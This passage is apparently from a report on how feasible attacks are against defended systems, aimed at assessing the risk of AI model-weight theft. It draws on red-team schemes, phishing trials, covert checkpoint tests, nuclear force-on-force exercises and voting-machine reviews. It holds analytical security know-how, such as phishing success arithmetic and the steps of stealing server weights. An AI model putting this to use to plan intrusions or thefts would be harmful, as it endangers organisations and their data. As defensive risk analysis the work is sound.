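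Regulators do not publish a breach rate partly because they do not regard a test as something a firm passes or fails. According to the Deutsche Bundesbank's *TIBER-DE*, the German version of the scheme, a test is successful if the people involved have performed it correctly, so a bank can have a successful test whether it stops every attack or the testers capture every flag. Confidentiality also matters, since the Bank of England publishes only anonymised findings.

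A simple rate would mislead anyway. Leg-ups raise the number of flags captured, and so would holes that the firm has already closed. Under the EU rules, the bank chooses its scenarios partly on whether the testers judge them feasible. Feasibility may refer only to practical and legal limits here, but if testers also discard attacks they expect to fail, the remaining ones will succeed more often than a fair sample would.

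The regulators could still usefully publish the share of flags that CBEST testers capture without help. Testers have to report which flags they captured and which they did not, and they must record any leg-up. With enough firms, the figure need not identify anyone. One year's tests would be too few, since even 13 successes out of 13 would rule out only success rates below about 79 per cent, but the programme has been running for more than a decade.

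Laboratory adversary emulation is a narrower test. In the product evaluations run by MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, a team carries out a known hacking group's methods on test machines running a vendor's security software and records which steps the software detects. The team does not have to find a way into a real organisation, and busy security staff do not have to notice the alerts. At CISA's government target in 2026, the software raised alerts but nobody responded. A high detection score is therefore a poor guide to how often an organisation using that product would be breached.

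### Phishing trials and the arithmetic of many targets

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed one of the largest phishing trials with a full count of attempts. The 2023 trial covered 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The trial used ten different emails, and clicking the link counted as a failure. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that got only an error page.

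Between 1.8 and 30.8 per cent of recipients clicked, depending on the email. The last two columns below show the chance that at least one person clicks, assuming people decide independently.

| Subject of the email | Share who clicked | At least one click among 10 people | Among 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.8% | 17% | 97% |
| DocuSign document | 9.6% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
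| Traffic ticket | 18.6% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Change in vacation policy | 30.8% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

If each of 200 people has a 2 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that none of them clicks is 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2 per cent, so the chance of at least one click is about 98 per cent. An attacker with a more tempting email needs far fewer targets. Sending the vacation email to ten people is as likely to produce a click as sending the Outlook email to 200.

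The average click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than in the control group, and how recently someone had taken the annual security course had no significant effect. Networks tend to improve after repeated tests, but these employees hardly did. The share who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7 per cent after the first month to 56 per cent by the end of the eight months.

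Ho and colleagues note, however, that people who click might not go on to type in a password or open a file. Even a stolen password may be useless, as CISA's team found at the health organisation that required a second proof of identity. Suppose, to use invented but plausible figures, that 2 per cent of people click, a quarter of those enter a password and one in five of those passwords gives useful access. Each email then has a 0.1 per cent chance of working. If an attacker sends 200 emails, at least one click is almost certain, but the chance of a foothold is 18 per cent, which scores 1 on RAND's scale.

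The assumption of independence is just as important, because defences often stop many emails at once. The hospital had set its mail filters to let the test emails through, but in two of the months a faulty setting left the filters on for one group of employees, and the filters quarantined nearly all of that group's test emails. These were standard templates from a security company, so an attacker's new email might be more likely to get through, but it too would probably reach either most of its targets or hardly any.

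Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of phishing emails that would otherwise have a 2 per cent click rate. If it checks each message separately, the click rate falls to 0.2 per cent, and an attacker who emails 200 people still has a 33 per cent chance of at least one click. If it instead detects 90 per cent of campaigns and blocks every message in them, the chance is only about 10 per cent, because emailing more people does not help the attacker when the filter detects the campaign.

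Employees can have the same effect on one another. If one person reports the email and the security staff remove it after 20 people have read it, the chance of a click drops from 98 to 33 per cent. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, but they cite earlier research suggesting that it may be an effective defence against mass phishing. An attacker can reduce the risk of being reported by writing to a few carefully chosen people. CISA's red team did this, and two of its seven targets ran a malicious file.

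Attackers can also try again with a different email, but assuming that the attempts are independent would again overstate their chances. At the trial's click rates, about 65 per cent of employees would have clicked at least once if each person's clicks had been independent from month to month, but 56 per cent did. Some people are evidently more likely to click than others, so later emails partly catch the same people again. This is a small disadvantage for an attacker who needs only one person to click.

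## Covert physical tests of guarded buildings, checkpoints and nuclear plants

Several American government agencies have had inspectors try to carry forbidden objects past guards, and have counted every attempt. Guards at airports and federal buildings missed between about half and nearly all of the objects. At nuclear power plants, mock attackers now lose almost every time. The plants are much better defended, but their guards also know that the attack is coming.

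### Airport checkpoints

The best-known count, which was leaked, comes from tests in which Department of Homeland Security inspectors posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners. They succeeded in 67 of 70 tests, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). Officials confirmed the figure, CNN reported in *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints.

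The inspectors succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 88 to 99 per cent. Any rate in that range would score 5 on RAND's scale. But the interval assumes the attempts were independent, which is doubtful. The news reports mention dozens of airports, while Inspector General John Roth told senators about tests at eight, according to 50SkyShades' *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing*. If Roth meant the same tests, the inspectors made about nine attempts per airport. Roth blamed technology and procedures as well as staff. A scanner that cannot detect a certain object will miss it every time, so the 67 misses may have had only a few causes.

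The inspectors work for the same department as the screeners and probably knew the procedures better than most smugglers would. They also had no reason to look nervous, since getting caught would only have meant a failed test.

Results of a later round of tests leaked in November 2017. According to a source quoted in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017), screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time. International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* gives the source's figure as about 80 per cent. The department classified the report, and neither article gives the number of tests.

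If the 80 per cent failure rate is right, screeners went from catching about 4 per cent of the objects in 2015 to 20 per cent in 2017. That makes little difference to someone who needs to get through only once. Someone who needed to get through five times in a row would have had an 80 per cent chance in 2015 and a 33 per cent chance in 2017, if each attempt were independent. The 2017 tests could have been easier, because the leaks do not show whether the inspectors carried similar objects both times.

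### Federal buildings

The Federal Protective Service protects about 9,000 American government buildings and hires private companies to guard the entrances of many of them. Goldstein (2009) told Congress in *Homeland Security* that GAO investigators had hidden the parts of a bomb on their bodies and walked past these guards at all ten buildings they tested, in four cities. They then assembled the device and carried it around several floors in a briefcase. The buildings were in a high security category, each with more than 450 employees and many visitors.

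The Washington Post's *Federal Protective Service Faulted After GAO Sting With Bomb Parts* put the cost of the materials at $150, well within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur (OC1). But as with the free software in Eligible Receiver, that figure doesn't account for the people involved, and GAO's investigators were professionals who had researched the device.

GAO chose the ten buildings by judgement and warned that the results do not apply to federal buildings in general. Even if the sample had been random, ten successes in ten tests would have ruled out only success rates below about 69 per cent. Poor training may explain some of the guards' failures. In one region, the service had not trained its 1,500 guards to use X-ray machines and metal detectors since 2004.

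GAO's investigators tested the guards again for its report *Federal Protective Service* (2025), this time carrying a bag that held a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. They made 27 attempts at 14 buildings, and the guards found the object in 14 of the attempts. The Federal Protective Service also runs its own covert tests. GAO examined the agency's records of 529 tests from fiscal 2020 to 2023, discarded 41 as unusable, and found that guards had missed the object in about half of the rest.

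Government Executive (May 2026) reported on covert tests by GAO at veterans' medical centres. At 8 of 16 sites, investigators got into rooms closed to the public, such as offices, treatment rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood. These tests are more relevant to theft than the others because the investigators were trying to reach a place, not just carry something through a door.

| Tests | Attempts | Got past the guards or staff | Share |
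|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints, 2015 | 70 | 67 | 96% |
| Federal buildings, GAO, 2009 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Federal buildings, the service's own tests, reported in 2010 | 53 | 35 | 66% |
| Federal buildings, the service's own tests, 2020–2023 | 488 | About half | About 50% |
| Federal buildings, GAO, 2025 | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| Closed rooms at veterans' medical centres, 2026 | 16 sites | 8 | 50% |

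The guards at federal buildings appear to have improved since 2009, but the tests also changed. In 2009 the investigators hid the parts on their bodies, while in the latest GAO tests the object was in a bag, where a guard with an X-ray machine is more likely to see it. Comparing the two sets of GAO tests therefore cannot show how much the guards improved.

The service's 488 tests are enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, if the records are right. GAO had doubts about the records. It found similar outcomes recorded as a pass in one case and a fail in another, and for more than 80 per cent of the tests the only reason given for failure was "human factor". In September 2025 the House of Representatives voted 402 to 0 for a bill that would require the service to collect and analyse its test results in a standard way, according to Government Executive (2025).

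Over the same four years, the guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items, but nobody knows how many they missed. Many were probably pocketknives and pepper spray, which are legal in many places and which visitors may not have tried to hide.

### Mock assaults on nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at American nuclear power plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock assault team attacks the plant. The attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. The NRC calls each minimum combination of equipment that would do this a "target set". Both sides use simulated weapons and laser equipment that registers hits.

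According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors prepared the 2025 exercises by walking through the plant, noting where the guards would stand, and rehearsing attacks on a model of the site. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command then helped write scenarios aimed at the weaknesses the inspectors had found. The attackers therefore started with much better information than most real attackers would have.

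The NRC held 33 exercises in 18 inspections that year and sorted them into four outcomes:

| Outcome | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the plant's approved defence plan effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers "destroyed" some of it first | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not carry out the plan effectively | 2 |
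| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |

Two of the 33 exercises were ineffective. That is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 20 per cent, which is almost exactly the range of a score of 1. From 2018 to 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises in total, and never more than two in a year. The NRC classed the resulting findings as having very low security significance, even though an ineffective exercise can mean that the attackers would have damaged the reactor.

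These outcomes do not show how far the attackers got. In an effective exercise, they may still have crossed the fence or entered a building before the guards stopped them. RAND would count either step as a success if it brought the attackers closer to their goal, so a success rate by RAND's standard could be much higher than 6 per cent.

Guards did much worse in the exercises that the NRC ran from 1991 to 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) covers 80 evaluations from that period, each of which could include several exercises. GAO counted how many times the guards lost at least one exercise:

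| Defences during the evaluation | Evaluations | Guards lost at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the plant's security plan | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Strengthened beyond the plan | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| All | 80 | 29 | 36% |

David Orrik, who ran the programme, gave a higher overall figure than GAO. *Inadequate Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (Brian, 2002) quotes his testimony that the tests revealed a significant weakness 46 per cent of the time. He defined a significant weakness as one that let the attackers "destroy" a whole target set. That is a stricter standard than counting every lost exercise, so his figure should have been lower. The two counts may cover different sets of evaluations, or GAO may have missed some defeats in the written reports.

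The fall from 54 per cent to 6 per cent is also smaller than it looks, because GAO counted evaluations, while the NRC now counts individual exercises. The two ineffective exercises in 2025 came from at most two of the 18 inspections, so the comparable share is up to 11 per cent. An evaluation with more exercises also gives the guards more chances to lose. If the older evaluations had four exercises each, for example, a 54 per cent chance of losing at least one would correspond to about an 18 per cent chance of losing each exercise. By the same calculation, the strengthened plants would have lost about 6 per cent of their exercises, the same share as in 2025.

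### Notice, extra guards and the assumed attacker

Before 2001, nuclear plants had up to 12 months' notice of an evaluation. Many used the time to add guards, fences or defensive positions, which they could remove afterwards. Plants that strengthened their defences lost less than half as often as the others. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though some of it may reflect other differences between the two groups of plants.

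GAO probably counted some strengthened plants as ordinary. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, plants used more guards than their security plans called for, on average 80 per cent more. Reports on only 11 of the 80 evaluations mentioned extra guards, so many of the 35 "ordinary" plants must have had them too. A plant with its usual guards might therefore have done worse than 54 per cent.

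The attackers were also weak. They were often off-duty guards or plant managers with no training in assault tactics, and some had an interest in losing. The NRC never gave them all the weapons and methods in its official description of the enemy, the "design basis threat". The official in charge told GAO that doing so would have made the guards lose too often and might have ended the programme.

The NRC has since corrected several of these faults. In November 2000 it stopped plants from adding guards or barriers for the test, and after the September 2001 attacks it ordered them to strengthen their permanent defences. It now supplies the attackers and the laser equipment, and visits each plant every three years instead of about every eight. The attackers are better trained and equipped than before but have been losing more often, which is good evidence that the plants became harder to attack.

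The guards still know when to expect an attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #151*, the NRC contacted plants about six weeks in advance. Advance notice is hard to avoid because a plant needs a second set of guards to protect it during the exercise. The tests at airports and federal buildings measured whether guards on an ordinary day noticed anything wrong. Force-on-force exercises mostly measure whether guards who expect an attack can defeat it, so a low failure rate is only weak evidence that they would be hard to surprise.

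The design basis threat also limits what the results can show. The number of attackers it assumes is secret. Brian cited published reports that before 2003 it was three outsiders with one passive helper inside, far fewer people than RAND's crime syndicate has. The NRC revised the threat in 2003 and described the new version as the largest that a private guard force should reasonably have to face under existing law. The NRC therefore based the threat partly on what the guards could handle. The exercises show that guards usually beat a force of that size, but a state could send a larger one.

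The defence is probably much better than it was in the 1990s against the attack that the exercises simulate, when the guards are expecting it. The 6 per cent rate is not an estimate of the chance that a real attack would succeed.

Comparable figures may not be available for much longer, because NRC staff proposed further changes in February 2026. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, argued that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had created a "win or lose" mindset and that pauses and simulations could distort the outcome. Staff proposed dropping the labels and letting plants write their own scenarios, subject to NRC approval. They also planned to cap how many elements of the design basis threat a scenario can combine, using a scoring method the industry would develop.

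According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the commissioners approved the new way of describing outcomes and the larger role for plants. They also decided that after the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe one exercise that the plant runs itself. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, called the replacement a "stage-managed event". Lyman is a long-standing critic of the NRC, but the staff paper also acknowledged that the changes could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. A plant that designs its own test and supplies the attackers will have the same incentives as the plants of the 1990s.

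### Three protesters at Y-12

A real break-in can reveal weaknesses that an announced exercise misses. On 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists entered the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, part of the American nuclear weapons programme. Oak Ridge Today reported that they allegedly cut through three fences, entered a high-security area, and painted slogans and splashed human blood on the building that holds bomb-grade uranium.

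Y-12 belongs to the Department of Energy, which tested its sites more rigorously than the NRC did. According to GAO's 2003 report, the department's rules called for yearly force-on-force exercises. The mock attackers were trained in offensive tactics and simulated at least the full threat that sites were assumed to face. The department also required sites to keep any security improvements they made for a test.

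The guards at Y-12 nevertheless failed to stop three intruders who wanted to be noticed eventually. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms. Y-12 had also neglected critical security equipment and relied too much on temporary substitutes. An exercise may not reveal these faults, because guards who expect an attack take alarms seriously and managers have a reason to repair equipment beforehand.

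Preparation can also undermine simpler tests. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of a security knowledge test in the patrol vehicle of a guard-force official at Y-12. Some of the guards were due to take the test the next day.

The break-in shows that three protesters without a state's resources could reach the outer wall of one of the most heavily guarded buildings in the country, though they did not get inside or take any uranium. It can't be used to estimate a success rate, because there is no count of similar attempts that guards stopped at the fence. The protesters were also willing to face prosecution, which most thieves would try hard to avoid. RAND's feasibility scores include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, so they could reasonably be lower than this case alone would suggest.

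### From the guard's desk to the server

Carrying a forbidden object past a guard is only the start of a physical theft. The investigators at federal buildings could enter as ordinary visitors, and the inspectors at airports had the same access as passengers. They had to hide an object but not explain why they were there. A data centre does not normally admit the public, so a thief would first have to get inside, perhaps with a false identity or an employee's help. Checkpoint tests therefore assume some access from the start, as does a penetration test that begins with an employee's login.

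The thief would also have to know which building held the weights, get into the right locked room and find the right machine among many similar ones. A large model may run across several machines, with no single one holding all the weights in memory. Disconnecting a server would probably alert the people who monitor it, and if the stored files are encrypted, the thief would need the decryption keys. The thief would then have to get a heavy machine out of the building past guards and cameras.

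A thief who tampered with a server would not have to carry it out of the data centre, but would need enough time alone with it to make the change without causing a fault that someone would investigate. The change would have to survive later inspections, and the data would still have to leave over the network or with someone who came back for it. The checkpoint tests measured none of these steps.

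The figures in this example are partly invented. Suppose a thief has a 96 per cent chance of getting equipment past the entrance, as at the airports, and a 50 per cent chance of reaching an area closed to the public, as at the veterans' medical centres. The thief then has a 30 per cent chance of getting into the server room, a 50 per cent chance of finding the right machine and a 50 per cent chance of leaving with a usable copy. The whole theft would succeed less than 4 per cent of the time, although the first step alone would score 5. A technician who already works in the server room faces only the last two steps and would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The technician's advantage would be larger in a building with better guards.

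By RAND's standard, getting a device past the front desk would count as a success only if the thief had some prospect of using it. The airport figure therefore does not measure how feasible it is to tamper with a server.

Force-on-force exercises at two American plants that process highly enriched uranium or similar material come closer to a complete theft, because the NRC also tests whether attackers can steal the material. It inspected one of the two plants this way in 2025, but the public report combines the results with those of the power plants. Even a separate result would be hard to apply to weights, because armed attackers who carry away a container of uranium have the material, while a thief who takes a server may still be unable to read the weights on it.

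### The courthouse in Iowa

A contract usually, but not always, protects testers from prosecution. In 2019, Iowa's judicial branch hired the security company Coalfire Labs to test its computers and buildings. The agreement covered physical tests at five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). The rules of engagement allowed lockpicking and other physical methods, as long as the testers caused no significant damage.

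In September of that year, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn got into the Dallas County courthouse. Kennedy writes in *A Message of Support* that they set off the alarm on purpose to see how quickly the police would respond, and then waited for them. Their arrest therefore doesn't show that the building's security would have caught a burglar.

The lawyer for DeMercurio and Wynn, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six law enforcement officers told the two they were free to go, but they were arrested anyway. Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* reports that they spent about 20 hours in jail on felony burglary charges and that bail was $100,000. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespassing and then dropped them.

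DeMercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, they agreed to settle for $600,000. They describe the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised. The payment suggests that the county preferred not to defend the arrest at trial. But a settlement is not a court ruling, so it does not establish what permission testers need when the client and the building's owner are different public bodies.

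Many AI developers keep their models in data centres that belong to other companies. A developer can authorise an attack on its own accounts, but it would need the cloud provider's consent to test the locks and guards, and the provider would have to consider its other customers. The testers might also want the local police to know, so that nobody gets arrested or shot. Each additional person who knows makes the test less likely to surprise the guards, whereas a real thief needs nobody's consent and can choose a night when no intruder is expected.

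## Voting machine reviews: small expert teams against certified systems

Before a voting machine is used in the United States, an official body usually certifies that it meets a written standard. Small teams of independent experts have later attacked several certified systems, and the size of those teams, the time they had and the access they were given are mostly public. These reviews let us compare a system's certification with the results of expert attacks on the same system.

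Three of the four reviews below examined machines away from polling places and the people who guard them. The fourth, a trial in Washington, D.C., was an attack on a running pilot system.

| Review | System | Team and time | Access | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2007 | Diebold, Hart, Sequoia | Several teams, about nine weeks | Machines, source code, documents | Bench |
| Ohio, 2007 | ES&S, Hart, Premier (formerly Diebold) | Several teams, about ten weeks | Machines, source code | Bench |
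| Washington, D.C., 2010 | Internet voting pilot | Four people, under 48 hours | Public source code and network diagram | Live servers, mock election |
| Georgia, 2020–2021 | Dominion ImageCast X | Two people, about 12 person-weeks | One voting device, one scanner, passwords | Bench |

The four reviews are not fully independent, because J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took part in three of them. The attackers came from a small group of specialists, so their success is weak evidence about what an ordinary professional could do.

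### California and Ohio, 2007

California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, hired the University of California to examine three vendors' voting systems, and gave the reviewers all the equipment, source code and technical information her office had. The review began on 31 May 2007, according to the digital-rights group EFF, and Bowen announced her decision on 3 August, just over nine weeks later.

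According to the California Secretary of State, two or three people read each vendor's documentation and six or seven read its source code. Separate red teams attacked the machines. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* lists eight people who covered both the Diebold and the Hart systems. If all eight worked full time until the end of July, they put in about 70 person-weeks, or 35 per system, which is about a fifth of the labour RAND assigns to a crime syndicate (OC3). The real figure was probably lower.

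The red teams compromised all three systems. But Bishop (2007) explains in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that they made no assumptions about "compensating controls", such as locks, seals and rules about who may touch a machine, so critics called the attacks unrealistic. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier quotes Matt Blaze, one of the source-code reviewers, who replied that the red teams had not cheated, because the machines' built-in security mechanisms "simply don't work properly". The source-code reports support his claim, but they don't show whether seals and watchful staff would have stopped an attacker, because nobody tested either. Blaze predicted that protecting the machines in real use would be very hard.

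The review was also short of time, and Schneier quotes Bishop, who oversaw the red teams, calling this the study's major problem. The teams would presumably have found more flaws with more time, so the number they reported is a minimum.

Bowen withdrew approval from all three vendors' systems and reapproved them on stricter conditions. Jackson (2007), in *E-voting machines still not reliable*, reports that the conditions all but banned two common models from polling places in the February 2008 primaries. Bowen also withdrew approval from a fourth system, made by ES&S, and restored it conditionally in January 2008 after separate red-team and source-code reviews.

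Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, ordered a similar study called EVEREST. Teams from two Pennsylvania universities and a security company worked on it between 1 October and 7 December 2007, according to the Ohio Secretary of State's *EVEREST* (2007). The reviewers of the ES&S system had about ten weeks to examine hundreds of thousands of lines of source code, and they found many flaws that the certifying authorities had missed. The Ohio Secretary of State's *Project EVEREST* (2007) describes separate penetration tests by another company, MicroSolved, including tests of physical access. Brunner announced that Ohio's systems had "critical security failures", Government Technology reported.

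The two states together reviewed products from four vendors and found serious weaknesses each time. If experts with source code nearly always find serious flaws, another such finding does little to distinguish a good machine from a bad one. It is more useful to know what access an attack needs, how many machines it reaches and whether anyone would notice.

### A live trial in Washington, D.C.

In 2010, the election board in Washington, D.C., planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website. It first held a mock election and invited anyone to attack the servers. According to *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012), the board announced the start date only three days in advance, but Halderman still put together a team of four from the University of Michigan, including two doctoral students and a member of the technical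 staff.

The team found a usable flaw after a few hours of reading the public source code. Within 48 hours of the pilot opening, it had almost complete control of the election server. Halderman's blog post from the time, *Hacking the D.C. Internet Voting Pilot*, gives 36 hours. The team replaced every vote on the server, arranged for later votes to be replaced too, and worked out how nearly everyone had voted. It also found a file of voters' login details for the real election, which was due to open days later.

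Four people working for two days put in less than two person-weeks, well below the six person-weeks that RAND's lone professional (OC2) might have. But few people have the team's experience. The server's logs contained only a handful of attacks by other testers, all simple and unsuccessful. Ambiguous legal protection and the short notice may have kept other skilled attackers away.

Officials were slow to notice the attack, even though they had invited public attacks that week and had more reason than usual to be watching. When the team had finished, it made the page that thanked people for voting play the university's fight song. Officials shut the servers down about 36 hours later, after someone on a mailing list asked about the tune. Their intrusion-detection system could not read the encrypted traffic that carried the attack.

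The team also got into network equipment at the testing site with a default password from an online manual. It then watched the server room through unprotected webcams to see whether the staff had noticed the break-in. In the logs, the team saw that people in Iran, India, China and New Jersey were trying to guess passwords on the same equipment, probably without knowing what it was for, and blocked them. Officials said afterwards that some of this equipment was not meant to be part of the trial. However, it was going to be used in the city's core network, which would have carried real votes. A penetration tester under contract would probably not have been allowed to test it.

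Some observers objected that the public source code gave the team an unrealistic advantage. Wolchok and colleagues answer that a determined attacker could get the code from a dishonest insider or a developer's computer, and could also find flaws without it. Both are plausible but take time, so the 48 hours apply to an attacker who already has the code.

The city dropped online ballot return for that November's election. In 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, testified against a bill in Maryland, telling legislators that every independent review had found that current technology cannot make electronic ballot return secure. The testimony was not based on a new test, but it is consistent with what happened in 2010.

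### Georgia's voting machines

According to Halderman (2023), Georgia used the Diebold machines that California had reviewed in elections across the state until the end of 2019, without repairing the flaws. It replaced them with Dominion's ImageCast X, a ballot-marking device. The voter chooses candidates on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a ballot that lists the choices as text and stores them in a QR code. A separate scanner reads only the QR code to count the votes.

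In a lawsuit brought by Georgia voters, a federal court allowed Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University to test one of the devices and a scanner under constant video monitoring. They had the cards and passwords that poll workers use. In about 12 person-weeks, twice the labour of RAND's single professional, they found flaws in practically every part of the device that an attacker could reach.

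Most of the attacks the reviewers developed require someone to handle an individual machine. The most serious one starts at the county's election management system, the computer officials use to prepare the ballot data. Workers copy this data to every voting device before an election, so a tampered file could install malicious software on all the devices in the county.

The court kept their report sealed from July 2021 until June 2023, but allowed them to share it with CISA. CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) lists nine flaws and recommends dealing with them "as soon as possible". An attacker would need physical access to a device, access to the management system, or a way to alter files before workers load them. CISA says election offices can prevent or detect such attacks by diligently applying its recommended safeguards, many of which are typically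 already standard practice where the devices are used. Neither CISA, nor Halderman, nor MITRE, the third party to the dispute, had evidence that anyone had used the flaws in an election.

### "Operationally infeasible"

Dominion's lawyers hired MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, to review Halderman's findings. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) took about six and a half weeks. MITRE had no access to the equipment, so it assumed the attacks worked as Halderman described and asked whether they could change the outcome of a Georgia election. It rated each attack's difficulty, time, detectability and scale as low, moderate or high, relying partly on its staff's experience. It judged all six scenarios "operationally infeasible".

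These ratings are expert judgements, as RAND's scores are, so they can't serve as an independent check on those scores. The dispute is useful because both sides accept that the attacks work in a laboratory but disagree about feasibility. Most of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions.

| | Halderman and Springall | MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the attack | Change votes, and possibly the outcome | Change the outcome |
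| Access to equipment and software | Insiders or thieves can provide it | Controls are strict and effective |
| Scale | One county computer can reach every device in the county | Five attacks reach one device at a time; controls block the sixth |
| Detection | Audits are rare and few voters check their ballots | Audits, vote counts and poll workers expose the attacks |

RAND counts a step towards the goal as a success, so malicious software on a single voting machine could receive a high score. MITRE required the whole attack to work, so its verdict of "infeasible" would not contradict that score.

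#### Access

Halderman had written that attackers with moderate skills and "very limited time and access" could carry out the attacks. MITRE fairly objected that he and Springall are experts who had a machine to themselves for weeks. Both statements can be true if one group develops the attack and another carries it out, because someone given a finished tool may need only a few minutes at a machine. But a feasibility rating for the whole operation has to include the work of developing the tool and the chance of getting a machine to develop it on.

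MITRE assumed "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software. In support, it listed the Georgia laws and rules that require officials to lock up, seal and track the equipment, but these don't show whether officials comply. The review also noted several times that an attacker might struggle to get the software or a machine "without the help of an insider or intruder". RAND's OC3 includes insiders, whom MITRE's assumption excludes.

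In January 2021, more than a year before MITRE began its review, election officials in Coffee County, Georgia, let outsiders copy their voting software. In an expert declaration for the lawsuit, Skoglund (2022) found that the outsiders had made complete copies of software and data from the management system, a central scanner and the voting devices. At least ten people, with ties to at least seven organisations, received the material over the next six months. The county's election director also gave two visitors more than 13 hours with the equipment. Halderman mentions related breaches in Michigan and Colorado. He also mentions a memo in which Coffee County's next election director described equipment stored in a room with an unlocked outside door.

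In June 2023, more than 25 security experts wrote to MITRE's chief executive, urging him to retract the review. Their case against its assumption about access is strong. One known breach among Georgia's 159 counties does not show that breaches are common, but an attacker needs only one copy of the software to develop an attack that works across the state. The breach is much weaker evidence that an attacker could then get a tampered file into another county's management system before an election, because that would require separate access there.

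#### Scale

Georgia's officials argued mainly that an attack would have to be too large to hide. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Setting the Election Security Record Straight* asked whether attackers could break into 2,700 precincts and put malicious software on 35,000 pieces of equipment without leaving a trace. They almost certainly could not, but the attack through the county computers would not require them to break into the precincts.

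The figures MITRE collected allow a rough estimate. About 5 million Georgians voted for president in 2020, 3.68 million of them in person. An attacker would have to switch about 12,500 votes to reverse a margin of 0.5 per cent. Suppose the malicious software switches one in-person ballot in 20.

| Route | Votes switched at each target | Targets needed |
|---|---|---|
| One voting device at a time | About 6 | About 2,200 devices |
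| County management systems | About 1,160 in an average county | About 11 counties |

Tampering with 2,200 machines by hand is hardly realistic, so MITRE's verdict on those attacks is convincing for a statewide election. It would be less convincing for a local election decided by a few votes. Breaking into 11 county offices is difficult, but the kind of crime syndicate RAND describes might manage it, and fewer offices would be enough if the attacker chose large counties. Halderman's report also argued that a tampered file could spread across the whole state, presumably if the attacker altered it before it reached the counties, but neither side tested this.

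#### Detection

If the software changes only the QR code, officials can detect the fraud by comparing the printed text with the count. Georgia's audits have a "risk limit" of 10 per cent, meaning that if the announced winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 90 per cent chance of revealing the error. But according to Halderman's report, the state required such an audit of only one contest every two years. MITRE listed detection by audit as an obstacle to five of the six attacks, and recommended making such audits standard practice.

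The software could also change the printed text to match the code. No audit would find that, because every record would be wrong in the same way. MITRE concluded that it lacked the information to assess this version, which is the hardest to detect, so "operationally infeasible" does not cover it.

Few voters would notice a wrong name on the ballot. In a mock election, Halderman's team secretly changed one vote on every printout, and only about 6 per cent of participants reported it. Researchers who watched Georgia voters in November 2020 found that 51 per cent barely glanced at their ballots. Halderman estimates that an attacker could reverse a close election while causing, on average, less than one complaint per polling place.

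That estimate is right if the attack covers the whole state. At a reporting rate of 6 per cent, 12,500 altered ballots would produce about 750 complaints, about one for every three or four of Georgia's 2,656 precincts. But if the attacker gets into only 11 average counties, the same complaints would come from about 180 precincts, at around four each. Officials might still blame the voters, but that cluster would be harder to dismiss. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to reach more counties, a trade-off that neither side works through.

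#### What each side can claim

The Georgia Secretary of State went further than MITRE, which had described tampering as "technically possible", and called the risks "theoretical and imaginary". The office's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023) treated the review as confirmation that the state's elections had "the toughest safeguards", although MITRE had assumed the safeguards worked and tested none of them. The state's own expert witness, Juan Gilbert, was more careful. According to TribLive, he wrote that "any computer can be hacked" by a determined attacker with enough access and knowledge, but that this did not make the devices impermissibly vulnerable.

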